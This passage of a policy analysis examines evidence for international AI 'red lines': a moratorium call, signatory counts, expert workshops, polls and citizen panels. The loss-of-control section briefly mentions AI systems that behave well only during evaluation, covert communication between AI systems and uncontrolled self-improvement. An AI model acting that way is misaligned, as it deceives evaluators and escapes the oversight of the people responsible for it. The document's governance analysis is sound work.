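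**The call for a moratorium on frontier AI** followed on 29 September and is the most demanding of these texts. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts signed it (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). They want companies to stop developing, deploying and selling frontier AI immediately, and investors to pause their financing. The full text appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026).

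They would end the moratorium only after five conditions had been met:

- independent certification of advanced models, including working shutdown mechanisms
- disclosure of safety spending, failed tests and serious incidents
- a legal duty to prevent harm to human rights and the environment, with criminal liability for executives
- a ban on systems with capabilities that people cannot reliably control, including recursive self-improvement that could outrun efforts to contain it
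- strict controls in critical sectors such as health and finance

The moratorium includes a red line, a ban on uncontrollable capabilities, that would presumably continue after the moratorium ended. The ban is also a sign that the two traditions behind AI red lines have moved closer together. The 2021 coalition that lobbied over the EU AI Act had not asked for any such ban. The signatories, who work on digital rights, labour, racial justice and similar causes, now cite experts' warnings of an existential threat alongside fraud, surveillance and the loss of entry-level jobs.

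The call is clear about what should stop, but its weak point is the definition of frontier AI. The definition covers advanced or autonomous models with "the potential to cause severe or widespread harm to humans", which could include a small model for designing toxins or a system that allocates welfare payments, as well as the largest chatbots. Taken literally, the halt on deployment would also require companies to withdraw products that people already use.

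### What a signature shows about agreement

The numbers of signatories look comparable only until one considers what people signed and when somebody counted them.

| Text | Main demand | Signatories and date of count |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing | Five red lines | 24 people (March 2024) |
| Global Call | An agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | More than 200 people and 70 organisations (22 September 2025); more than 300 people and 90 organisations (30 July 2026) |
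| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | 33 principles | 908 people and 313 organisations (5 December 2026) |
| Statement on recursive self-improvement | Limits until it is safe | 9 people and 22 organisations (28 September 2026) |
| Moratorium call | A halt to frontier AI until five conditions hold | More than 60 organisations and experts (undated count of a text from 29 September 2026) |

The number of signatures a statement gets probably depends as much on the organisers' effort and contacts as on its wording. The statement on recursive self-improvement had far fewer signatures than the Global Call, but they were counted only four days after publication, whereas the Global Call's team had spent much longer than it expected gathering support before its launch. The Pro-Human AI Declaration has the longest list of signatories even though it contains specific prohibitions.

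The totals also overlap. FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Bengio and Stuart Russell as signatories of the first three IDAIS statements, and both also signed the Global Call and the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The 22 organisations behind the statement on recursive self-improvement include the three that issued it. Nobody publishes how many people declined, so a list of 300 names could represent nearly everyone the organisers asked or a small minority.

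A signature may mean less than full agreement with the text. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, signatories say only that they "agree with the spirit" of the principles. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation, used the same phrase in a statement attached to its endorsement. It added eight policies on workers' rights and warned against treating the adoption of AI as inevitable. Few other signatories explain their position in such detail, so there is no way to tell how many have similar reservations.

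Most signatories cannot commit anyone else. Former presidents no longer speak for their countries, and Zaremba's signature does not bind OpenAI. But some signatures are better evidence of broad concern than another hundred from people who already campaign on AI risk. These include the signatures of senior employees, who had something to lose by publicly asking governments to restrict their employers, of the Chinese and Western experts who signed together in Beijing, and of Bannon and Rice, who agree on little else.

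Scientists' statements and open letters are weak evidence about where a red line should lie. When two people signed the Beijing statement, agreeing to forbid "serious" losses, one could have had a loss of one million dollars in mind and the other a loss of one billion. To find out, someone would have to ask them to choose between specific figures.

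## Expert workshops

Workshop organisers can ask participants exactly what they would forbid and how anyone could tell that a system had crossed the line. The organisers of the Global Call did this at a series of events between October 2025 and March 2026. The best documented event took place in London on 4 December 2025, at a conference called the Athens Roundtable.

### The London session

About 140 people attended the Roundtable, and 76 of them, from 16 countries, joined a closed afternoon session on red lines. They came from governments, AI companies, civil society and universities, and some represented the OECD, UNESCO or national AI safety institutes. The Future Society asked them to name risks that nobody should ever permit. Facilitated groups then considered whether a red line against each risk would be politically feasible, measurable and clear.

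The session followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This lets officials and company employees speak freely. It also means that outsiders cannot tell whether a proposal to restrict AI companies came from a campaigner or a company employee. The Future Society transcribed the discussions, removed the names and analysed the text using a software platform called deliberAIde.

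The Future Society cautions that the results "do not represent full consensus" and describes them as ideas that gathered "notable support". It does not define that phrase or count supporters, so readers cannot tell whether ten people or 70 supported a proposal.

The results cover seven domains: manipulation and children's safety, loss of control, CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, control of critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons, and human rights and justice. An annex lists children's safety as a separate, eighth domain.

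### Manipulation and children's safety

One proposed red line would forbid deploying systems with "superhuman persuasion" abilities based on behavioural targeting or psychological profiling. A system would cross this line if it could threaten the autonomy of a large share of its users by shifting their beliefs or making them fall in love with it.

Participants also suggested distinguishing unacceptable persuasion from ordinary persuasion by asking whether the system has a hidden loyalty. A chatbot that secretly serves its provider's interests would be unacceptable, but one that is open about its purpose would not. This test is more promising than a ban on persuasive skill alone because investigators could look for hidden loyalties in a system's instructions and training data, without having to decide when persuasion becomes superhuman.

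To measure manipulation, participants proposed uplift studies that compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. For instance, all three could try to change strangers' opinions on the same question. A system would cross the red line if it increased the effect by more than an agreed margin, but the session did not set that margin. A short experiment would miss the influence of a companion chatbot that someone talks to every night for a year. Participants recognised that such harms accumulate, and wanted companies to keep monitoring widely used systems after release.

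The main obstacle was proving that an AI system had caused harm, since people react differently to the same chatbot and harm may appear late. Several participants feared that the industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" would postpone action indefinitely. But the proposed measurement, an uplift study, is a way to produce such evidence, so it could cause the delay they feared.

For children, the proposal at the session was to put the burden of proof on developers, as with medicines. A company would have to show that a product was safe before children could use it. Other participants objected that broad restrictions could violate children's rights to free expression and association, or stop them from learning how to live with AI.

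### Loss of control

Participants discussed an outright ban on systems that update their own weights in real time. Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned. If they change while the system is in use, the results of earlier safety tests may no longer apply.

The ban is too broad because it would also cover some spam filters and recommendation systems, which learn continuously from their users. It is also too narrow, because participants were just as worried about companies using AI to automate their research, which does not require real-time updates. A company could keep each model's weights fixed and still use it to design the next one.

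Participants in the session proposed that regulators measure how well companies follow their own published safety frameworks. Providers of computing power would log large workloads so that regulators could see when development was speeding up. Certain capability milestones, which participants left undefined, would automatically trigger stricter limits.

Using the companies' own frameworks avoids a long negotiation over thresholds, but companies can rewrite those frameworks. Less than three months after the session, Anthropic abandoned its pledge never to train or deploy a new model without sufficient safety measures, according to CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*. CeSIA's *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions* (2026) gives that decision as one reason CeSIA organised another workshop in London, for AI company employees and safety researchers.

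One obstacle was that self-improvement has no natural threshold. Participants also expected governments and companies to claim national security exemptions and to present superficial human oversight as sufficient. Current tests may also fail to detect a system that behaves well only during evaluation.

### CBRN weapons

This red line would forbid AI systems from giving any information or instructions that could help malicious actors develop CBRN weapons. Unlike the IDAIS statement from Beijing, it is not limited to substantial help. Read literally, it would cover much of an ordinary chemistry course, and a model usually cannot determine whether the person asking is malicious.

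Participants in the session suggested bringing weapons experts together to describe the dangerous knowledge in terms that AI developers could build into filters. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began a list of possible AI misuses in a March 2026 report. Such a list helps developers decide what a model should refuse, but it does not measure how much the model would help someone who got past the filter. The session proposed no measurement for this domain, although participants recommended uplift studies for persuasion, and the same method could test whether a model helps novices with harmless tasks that require similar skills.

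The obstacles were rivalry between major powers, particularly the United States and China, and the military value of the weapons. Several participants therefore preferred to rely on existing weapons treaties and persuade international courts that these already cover AI, which would avoid negotiating a new and possibly weaker text. But international courts can generally rule on a dispute only if the states involved have accepted their jurisdiction, and a state that wants to avoid constraints has little reason to accept it.

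### The other four domains

On cyber capabilities, participants wanted to keep advanced models away from sensitive national data until the models had passed a security audit. On critical infrastructure, they wanted AI to be allowed to recommend actions but never to carry them out without human involvement. They expected some governments to resist, because being slow to modernise a power grid or financial system may badly hurt a country's economy.

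A red line on autonomous weapons would require a human to confirm every lethal attack and forbid giving any AI system the ability to launch nuclear weapons by itself. Compliance would be hard to verify because an inspector may be unable to tell whether an officer considered the decision or simply pressed the button.

On **human rights and justice**, participants wanted to prohibit AI from deciding criminal sentences or monitoring people for their political beliefs. They also wanted everyone to have a way to challenge AI decisions that materially affect their lives. This last demand is a condition on using AI, so it resembles the EU's high-risk rules more than a red line.

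The domains overlap a good deal. For example, a ban on covert communication between AI systems appears under loss of control, cyber capabilities and critical infrastructure. A different editor could have grouped the same conversations into five or ten domains.

### Checking compliance

Many participants warned that red lines would be merely symbolic without technical verification. The Future Society reports "strong consensus" on compulsory testing by independent evaluators before release, firmer wording than it uses for any of the red lines.

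The same consensus covered cryptographic commitments. A developer would record a statement about a system's training and abilities in a form that would let an auditor detect any later changes. This method cannot show that the original statement was true, so it is useful only alongside independent testing.

Participants also discussed a market for licensed certifiers. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, and private organisations would develop technical criteria and test models against them. Certifiers that did this badly could lose their licences. The proposal was based on UL Solutions, a company that certifies product safety. If developers could choose their own certifier, a lenient one might attract the most business, and the government would need to audit the certifiers.

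### Evidence from AI incidents

A parallel session that afternoon considered how to prevent and prepare for serious AI incidents, and The Future Society (2026) published a separate report on that session. The organisers paired the two subjects because they see incident reports as evidence for red lines.

The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) describes how incidents can show governments that a system is approaching or has crossed an existing red line, and can reveal harms that need a new one. In this account, red lines in turn define when governments should intervene together. For this to work, countries would need common reporting rules, secure information sharing and a way to get incident data to regulators.

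Sexual deepfakes show how incidents can lead to a prohibition. The Future Society's account of the red lines session mentions formal investigations by the UK regulator Ofcom and the European Commission into AI products that generated sexualised images of children. In July 2026 the EU adopted its ban on AI systems that create such material. Because there were already victims, lawmakers did not have to rely on a forecast of harm.

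The method is much weaker for catastrophes, because the first serious incident might be irreversible. Near-misses could partly make up for the lack of past incidents. An AI company that discovers a user seeking help with a pathogen has valuable evidence, but it may not want to publicise how close its model came to helping.

Incident counts also depend on how thoroughly people look for incidents. Documented incidents reached a record in 2025, which could reflect more harm, wider use of AI or better reporting. A government that chose red lines by counting incidents would probably focus on common, visible harms and neglect rare ones that could kill far more people.

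### The rest of the series

The Global Call's website lists six workshops in five countries. Besides the London session, there was one in New York in October 2025, one in Singapore at AAAI (a large AI research conference), one in Delhi and two in Paris. The website gives no list of participants, questions or separate results for the New York and Singapore workshops. In an online discussion of the Global Call, Segerie, CeSIA's director, wrote that he had just run a workshop "to prioritize concrete red lines", which suggests that the participants had a list of candidates to work from.

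The Delhi workshop on 18 February 2026 had the same title as the London session, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. AI Safety Connect hosted it during a day of events alongside the Indian government's AI summit. The speakers, who included officials from Brazil, Denmark, Japan and Singapore, were to examine where red lines were already forming and where countries agreed.

The next workshop took place later that month at the IASEAI conference in Paris. The Future Society's account, *Where Do We Draw the Line?*, describes the workshop's subject as how to reach enforceable red lines. CeSIA had planned the workshop partly to propose common risk thresholds. By this stage, the organisers seem to have been less concerned with which risks to include than with how to make rules about them.

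The event at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, was more of a talk than a workshop. Outgoing's events listing, *Les mardis de l'IA I From Principles to Practice*, dates it to 10 March 2026 and classifies it as an educational talk. CeSIA, which helped organise it, called it a panel discussion in its newsletter. The programme, Sciences Po's *From Principles to Practice*, allotted 70 minutes to a roundtable of invited speakers, including ten minutes for questions. The description does not mention red lines.

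### Did six domains surface independently?

The organisers claim on the Global Call's website that the same six risk domains "surfaced independently" at every workshop: CBRN weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. They call this "potential convergence" on what is unacceptable. The list would be strong evidence of expert agreement if six unconnected groups had produced it without help.

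The workshops shared some organizers and speakers. The Future Society and CeSIA manage the Global Call, and one or both helped to run at least the London, Delhi and Sciences Po events. Nicolas Miailhe, who founded The Future Society, also co-founded AI Safety Connect, the host in Delhi. Tim Clement-Jones, a member of the House of Lords, and Juha Heikkilä of the European Commission spoke at both the Athens Roundtable and Sciences Po. Because the London session was anonymous, outsiders cannot tell how many of its participants attended other workshops.

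The Global Call's material already covered all six domains before the London session. The examples given at its launch covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and systems that people cannot control. The text that signatories endorsed included a warning about "large-scale manipulation of individuals including children". Both the London and Delhi sessions explicitly built on the call, so participants who had read it could simply have repeated its concerns.

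The Future Society names the same six risks in describing its work. That description is undated, so the organisation may have taken the list from the workshops. Either way, the people who grouped the participants' comments into domains were not neutral about the result.

The table compares the six domains with the two accounts of the London event and a dialogue that the ethics organisation Globethics held in Geneva in 2025.

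| Domain | Global Call's six | London session report | Summary of the Roundtable | Globethics dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mainly nuclear |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Raised, but disputed |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hacking of nuclear systems |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
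| Children's safety | Yes | Yes | Not listed separately | Yes |
| Critical infrastructure | No | Yes | Yes | Not a separate heading |
| Human rights and justice | No | Yes | Not listed | Yes |

The organisers claim only that the six domains came up everywhere, so the two extra domains from London do not contradict them, but they do show that the six are a selection. The summary of the Roundtable omits loss of control, one of the campaign's central concerns, probably because it was only giving examples. The selection matters more for human rights and justice, because the list of six does not show that participants in London discussed political surveillance and automated sentencing.

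The claim is weakest for Sciences Po, where a panel had an hour to discuss AI governance in general. The speakers may well have mentioned all six risks, but that would not amount to a group of experts identifying red lines.

An event page from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) is another apparent confirmation with a similar problem. It credits "independent expert assessments" with identifying four main concerns: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. These match four of the six, but the page also cites the Global Call, so the match may reflect shared sources.

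The workshops support the more modest conclusion that the people this campaign brings together tend to worry about the same broad subjects. Agreement on subjects is also the easiest kind to reach. The London participants, for example, could all accept "CBRN threats" as a heading and still disagree about whether a model may explain how a nerve agent works.

### A better test of convergence

A proper test would need organisers with no connection to the Global Call or to one another. They would recruit people who had not signed the Call and ask an open question, such as which uses or behaviours of AI, if any, should never be permitted. Participants would write their answers privately before any discussion, so that a confident speaker could not set the agenda.

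The organisers could also measure the effect of prompting by giving the Global Call's text to half the groups, chosen at random. Suppose 80 per cent of the people who had read it named children's safety, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Most of the apparent agreement on that subject would come from the prompt. If the figures were 80 and 75, the participants would largely have agreed without it.

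Before the workshops, the organisers would publish rules for sorting answers into domains. Two people would apply the rules separately, without knowing which workshop each answer came from, and the organisers would report how often the two disagreed. The organisers would also publish every domain with the number of people who named it.

Even this test would not make experts fully independent, because they read one another's work. Su Cizem, an analyst at The Future Society, says in Into AI Safety's *Drawing Red Lines w/ Su Cizem* that AI safety is a niche field in which "most of us do consult very similar resources". It would therefore help to recruit people from outside the field, such as judges, doctors and weapons inspectors, and see whether their lists matched.

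### The Globethics dialogue

Globethics held three roundtables at its Global Ethics Forum in 2025. One dealt with AI safety and another with AI's effect on knowledge, and the third was a dinner that included delegates from 12 diplomatic missions. Globethics' *Harnessing the Power of AI* (2026) groups the risks they raised under seven headings:

- the motives behind AI adoption
- harm to critical thinking, culture and education
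- excessive trust in automated decisions
- bias and poor representation
- gaps in digital infrastructure
- companies' influence over regulation
- a fragmented geopolitical climate

The discussions under these headings overlap with several of the six domains, though none of the headings matches a domain exactly. Participants worried about AI in nuclear command systems, and an ambassador called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Participants also discussed chatbots that had given harmful responses to suicidal users, and reports of other chatbots sexually manipulating children. Several people wanted every system to have a built-in stop button, a requirement similar to the termination obligation in the 2018 Universal Guidelines.

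Participants disagreed most sharply over superintelligence. A parliamentarian asked whether the group was taking it seriously, and others replied that talk of existential risk distracts from surveillance, discrimination and wars in which AI already plays a part. One expert insisted that AI is not intelligent but "just probability", though the complaint that present harms are neglected does not depend on that view.

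The mismatch comes partly from the questions the organisers asked. In London, they asked what nobody should ever permit, which directs attention to extreme cases. Globethics asked about real-world risks and devoted a session to knowledge and learning, so education unsurprisingly became a leading concern.

Globethics is not a fully independent comparison either, because it signed the Global Call and had held a dinner on catastrophic AI risks with IASEAI earlier in 2025. Still, its participants produced a noticeably different list, which suggests that not every group of experts would name the same six domains.

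The two groups can also mean different things by the same words. Globethics recommends "clearly defined red lines on existential risks" and wants companies to assess such risks before selling a product. But its examples of what to assess include the decay of knowledge and the erosion of minority languages. Sorting the answers by vocabulary alone would make this look like agreement with the campaigners who fear engineered pandemics.

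## Surveys, public consultations and interviews

Surveys and interviews can record each person's view separately and reach people who would not be invited to a closed workshop. But respondents can only answer the questions they are asked, and few of the questions in 2025 and 2026 named a specific AI red line.

### The consultation for the Paris summit

Before France hosted an international AI summit in February 2025, a group that included The Future Society, Sciences Po and the online consultation platform Make.org asked citizens and experts for their views. *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024) reports the results of the citizen consultation, which ran online from 16 September to 4 November 2024. The 11,661 participants cast 121,325 votes, about ten each, and submitted 575 proposals, of which the organisers accepted 502. *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*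 lists the insurer AXA and the consultancy Capgemini Invent among the supporters.

Participants suggested ways for AI to serve the public good and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers then grouped similar proposals into ideas. "Popular" ideas came from proposals with more than 63 per cent of votes in favour, and "controversial" ideas from those with less than 55 per cent in favour and more than 20 per cent against.

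Two of the resulting ideas resemble prohibitions. "Stop the use of AI", which combined 14 proposals, was controversial. "Limit AI to specific uses and sectors", which combined 27, was popular. Its supporters wanted restrictions in education, recruitment and the arms sector, but were more relaxed about medical research. Taken literally, this idea is stricter than any red line, because it would forbid every use that nobody had approved. Its supporters probably meant something milder, since they also asked for public debates about where AI belongs.

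The participants never voted on a list of red lines, and the question encouraged them to think about benefits. A participant who wanted to ban self-replicating AI would have had to raise the subject unprompted. The participants were also self-selected, so the vote shares do not represent any country's population.

The Future Society led the expert half. Its *Citizens and Experts Unite* describes the respondents as "over 200 leading voices" from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations. Later accounts sometimes call them 200 expert organisations, which is a stronger claim, because an expert who answers a questionnaire does not necessarily speak for their employer.

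### How red lines came first

Sixty-one people attended an official side event of the summit on 11 February 2025. The organisers presented the results of the consultation, and participants used a polling platform to suggest ways to fill gaps in AI governance. The organisers condensed the suggestions into 15 priorities. The Future Society and Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, then merged these into ten and sent them to civil society networks. Forty-four organisations ranked them between 15 and 25 February.

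*10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores, with 10 points for an organisation's first choice, 9 for its second, and so on down to 1.

| Priority (shortened) | Average points |
|---|---|
| Legally binding red lines | 7.25 |
| Independent audits and verification of safety commitments | 6.52 |
| Crisis management and rapid response | 5.98 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5.27 |
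| A strong role for civil society | 4.73 |
| Support for the network of AI safety institutes | 4.36 |
| Regular scientific reports on AI risks | 4.21 |
| "AI for Good" projects | 3.77 |
| Sustainability, equity and labour protections | 3.57 |
| Regular AI summits | 3.16 |

An organisation that ranked all ten items gave out 10 + 9 + ... + 1 = 55 points, so the averages would add up to 55 if every organisation had done so. They add up to 48.82, so some organisations left items unranked, and those items received no points. The shortfall of 6.18 points is close to the 6 points (3 + 2 + 1) that would be missing if every organisation had ranked only seven items.

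Each average therefore depends on how many organisations ranked an item and how high they ranked it. Red lines could have scored about 7.25 because all 44 organisations put them third or fourth, which would show broad, moderate support. They would have scored almost the same, 7.27, if 32 organisations had put them first and 12 had left them out, which would show a serious split. The average alone does not show which of these happened, although Jeanmaire and colleagues treat a higher average as a sign of stronger consensus.

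Ranking also forces people to separate options they may value equally. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 experts on European AI governance in 2024. Some found the ranking questions difficult because they considered many options equally important, so the researchers dropped ranking from the second round.

The wording of the winning item is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. It called for red lines "prohibiting certain high-risk or uncontrollable AI systems incompatible with human rights obligations". An organisation that wanted to ban facial recognition could rank this first, and so could one that feared losing control of advanced AI. The word "certain" leaves open which systems would be prohibited. Jeanmaire and colleagues suggest that the examples in the Beijing statement, such as autonomous replication, probably helped red lines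 to win, but the survey had no question about what respondents had in mind.

Merging 15 priorities into ten may also have helped the broadest items. The second-ranked item combined audits for bias, transparency and accountability with checks on safety promises and penalties for breaking them, so it too could appeal to several groups.

The Future Society helped to run every stage of this process and later co-organised the Global Call. Organisations in its network may have been unusually receptive to red lines. Jeanmaire and colleagues fairly call their sample modest and the ranking a starting point. The ranking is reasonable evidence that these 44 organisations wanted binding prohibitions more than another summit. The 11,000 citizens answered a different question, so their responses are not evidence that they agreed with the organisations.

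### What AI researchers thought

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) covers one red line in detail. In August and September 2025, the team interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about AI systems that do AI research. They asked whether any red lines should apply to such systems, and in some interviews they also discussed the Beijing wording on self-improvement. They used "red line" in its looser sense of a trigger for a large response, so a participant could support one without supporting a ban.

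Twenty of the 25 participants considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were divided on whether red lines were a good response. Some participants had no clear view on red lines. Field and colleagues sort the answers by affiliation, but the groups are too small for a reliable comparison: seven researchers at the leading AI companies, four who had left those companies, nine academics, three people elsewhere in industry and two at non-profits. The quoted doubts come from current and former company employees and from both non-profit researchers, so a wish to avoid regulation cannot explain all of them.

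Views of the danger itself differed more clearly by affiliation. The academics were more sceptical that AI would improve itself explosively, and people who doubt this can happen have less reason to want a rule against it.

Participants on both sides of the question saw three difficulties with red lines:

- **Specification.** One non-profit researcher complained: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. For example, a regulator could easily enforce a maximum score on a test of AI research skills. But a system might exceed the score and be harmless, or stay below it and still speed up research dangerously.
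- **Verification and enforcement.** A company researcher expected it to be "a nightmare" to get people to prove that they were complying. Others thought that enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance or authoritarian control.
- **Timing and competition.** A red line that comes too early may block useful work, and one that comes too late is useless. One participant predicted that any threshold chosen now would look "pretty silly" later.

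The specification problem, which also lay behind the dispute over perplexity, is the hardest to avoid.

Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being prompted. They and others suggested requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research, and more visibility into models that companies use only internally. A red line on public release would not affect those models, and half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves. But governments would also need to decide in advance what to do with the information. Otherwise, they could watch a company approach a dangerous capability and still have no agreed reason to intervene.

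Field and colleagues conclude that researchers were sceptical of red lines, which is a stronger claim than their finding that researchers were divided. They acknowledge that the sample was not random. Of the 182 people they invited, 25 took part. A single researcher identified the themes in the transcripts, and the AI model Claude sorted participants into categories for the charts. The interviews are valuable for the objections they record, which would be worth answering even if only one person had raised them, but they cannot show how common those objections are. They also took place more than a year before METR's study of AI progress at Anthropic.

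### What Americans would forbid

Pollsters in the United States asked more directly about specific prohibitions. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,133 adult citizens about 15 things that publicly available AI tools might do. The table shows ten of them.

| Use | Should not be allowed | Should be allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit content of children | 92% | 2% |
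| Sexually explicit content of real adults without consent | 89% | 4% |
| Instructions for making illegal drugs | 87% | 5% |
| Instructions for making weapons | 81% | 7% |
| Identifying private individuals in images without consent | 78% | 8% |
| Recommending how people should vote | 73% | 11% |
| Definitive medical diagnoses or treatment plans | 62% | 18% |
| Medical information without a definitive diagnosis | 54% | 27% |
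| Personalised legal advice | 49% | 27% |
| Advice on investments and finance | 35% | 40% |

The first two rows match the prohibitions that the EU added in 2026. The lower rows are a reason not to choose red lines by majority opinion. More than half of respondents would stop chatbots from giving medical information, although millions of people use them for this and none of the main campaigns has proposed a ban. People who say that something "should not be allowed" may mean anything from mild disapproval to a ban under all circumstances.

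The answers also do not follow the order of severity, as more people would forbid instructions for drugs than for weapons. One reason may be that "weapons" covers everything from hunting bows to nerve agents. YouGov did not ask about CBRN weapons separately, so the 81 per cent figure does not measure support for the Global Call's example.

People may also oppose a company doing something without wanting the government to ban it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compares the views of AI researchers and the American public on building AI with experiences of its own, such as pain. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), the public averaged 0.20 on the statement that developers should never build such AI, and researchers averaged −0.70. But the public averaged −0.13 on whether governments should ban it. Both of the public's averages are close to zero, but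 they suggest that a survey on red lines should ask separately whether developers should avoid something and whether governments should ban it.

### How the question changes the answer

The polling company Morning Consult ran two polls in early 2026 on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the uses that Anthropic had refused to allow the US military. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) found that 79 per cent of 1,976 adults wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

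Less than two weeks later, Morning Consult asked 2,200 adults three questions on the same subject for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) gives the exact wording.

| Question (shortened) | For human control | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Do you agree that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment? | 75% | 11% |
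| Do you support requiring a human operator to approve lethal force? | 72% | 13% |
| Should AI weapons ever be allowed to decide on their own when to take a life? | 57% | 29% |

About 15 per cent were unsure each time, so support dropped in the last row because more people gave the opposite answer. The direction of the question is a likelier explanation for this than the word "ever". Supporters of human control could answer yes to the first two questions but had to answer no to the third, and people tend to agree with whatever a pollster suggests. The word "ever" might have made some people think of exceptions, but the ITIF question was just as absolute, with "always" and "any", and it drew the highest support. A majority favoured human control on all three questions, but a campaigner who quotes only the highest figure overstates the size of that majority.

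Summaries can exaggerate further. The headline of Rocco (2026), in *New Poll*, said that three-quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the poll, 76 per cent were concerned about government AI surveillance, but 57 per cent supported limits on it.

Respondents also distinguished between developing a weapon and using it. In the ITIF poll, 49 per cent would research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, 21 per cent would deploy them, and 13 per cent opposed even research. A ban on use would therefore have far more support than a ban on development. Three-quarters also thought AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. That objection supports a moratorium, and some respondents who hold it might accept autonomous weapons if the technology improved.

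The same ambiguity affects polls on superintelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), 64 per cent of 2,000 adults felt nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits this figure into 30 per cent who opposed it permanently and 34 per cent who would allow it once developers had shown it was safe and controllable, so only the first group wanted a red line.

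Support for a ban also depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* describes a poll of 1,007 likely voters who had to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 per cent to 21. Either side of a debate could quote one of these results, but the comparison with standards is more useful for choosing red lines, because governments considering a ban can usually choose standards instead.

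Most respondents had thought little about these subjects. In the ITIF poll, 56 per cent had heard little or nothing about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Polls like these can show a politician that a prohibition would be popular, but not where its boundary should be.

### Panels that have time to think

A Delphi study gives experts more time. They answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons, and may revise their answers. This avoids some of the pressure to conform that participants feel in a workshop.

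*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks, not red lines. For 18 of the risks, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10 per cent if organisations and governments carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, five risks remained above that level: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

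The second list is a sensible place to look for red lines, because a prohibition is easier to justify where ordinary safeguards are not enough. But only the first two risks lead readily to a prohibition. A government could not prevent inequality by forbidding any single act.

The probabilities warrant caution. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 85 per cent. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but it is still startlingly high. The broad definition of "catastrophic", which included both a million deaths and a financial loss of 100 billion dollars, may partly explain this. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies. The figures are better for comparing risks than for calculating a risk threshold.

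In November 2025, a Swiss university research centre brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for four days to deliberate on AI. The participants heard from experts and politicians, chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces all 20, and none would prohibit a use or behaviour of AI. The participants asked for a federal AI office, labels for human-made work and help for people who lose their jobs. In the preamble, they also called for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself but did not specify any.

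Nobody asked the assembly to consider red lines, and its discussions began with issues it chose itself, so the absence of red lines does not show that informed citizens reject them. An assembly that spent four days on five draft prohibitions, hearing from critics and supporters of each, would provide much better evidence, but nobody seems to have held one.

In a survey before the assembly, 90 per cent of 734 respondents agreed that AI systems should always make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, and 2 per cent disagreed. This rule resembles a red line banning undisclosed impersonation.

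### Who is missing

The Swiss organisers were unusually open about how their sample narrowed. They wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses, and 734 people answered the survey. Of these, 177 were willing and available to attend for four days. The volunteers were more likely to have a degree and slightly less likely to be on the political right. A weighted lottery corrected some of this imbalance, but it could not include the roughly 90 per cent who never replied.

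Almost all the polls on specific prohibitions come from the United States. They cannot show what people in China think, and an international red line would need China's agreement. A professor in China told Field and colleagues that many Chinese researchers doubt an intelligence explosion is possible, but one person's impression is weak evidence. The American polls also included only adults, although several of the most popular prohibitions concern children.

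*Pathways to Inclusion* (Gálvez Callirgos, 2025) surveyed 85 civil society organisations for Globethics, most of them in Africa and the rest mainly in Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Those that had recently taken part in AI governance rated their own influence at 3.2 out of 5. Respondents rated how well existing arrangements represented their region's interests at 2.76 out of 5.

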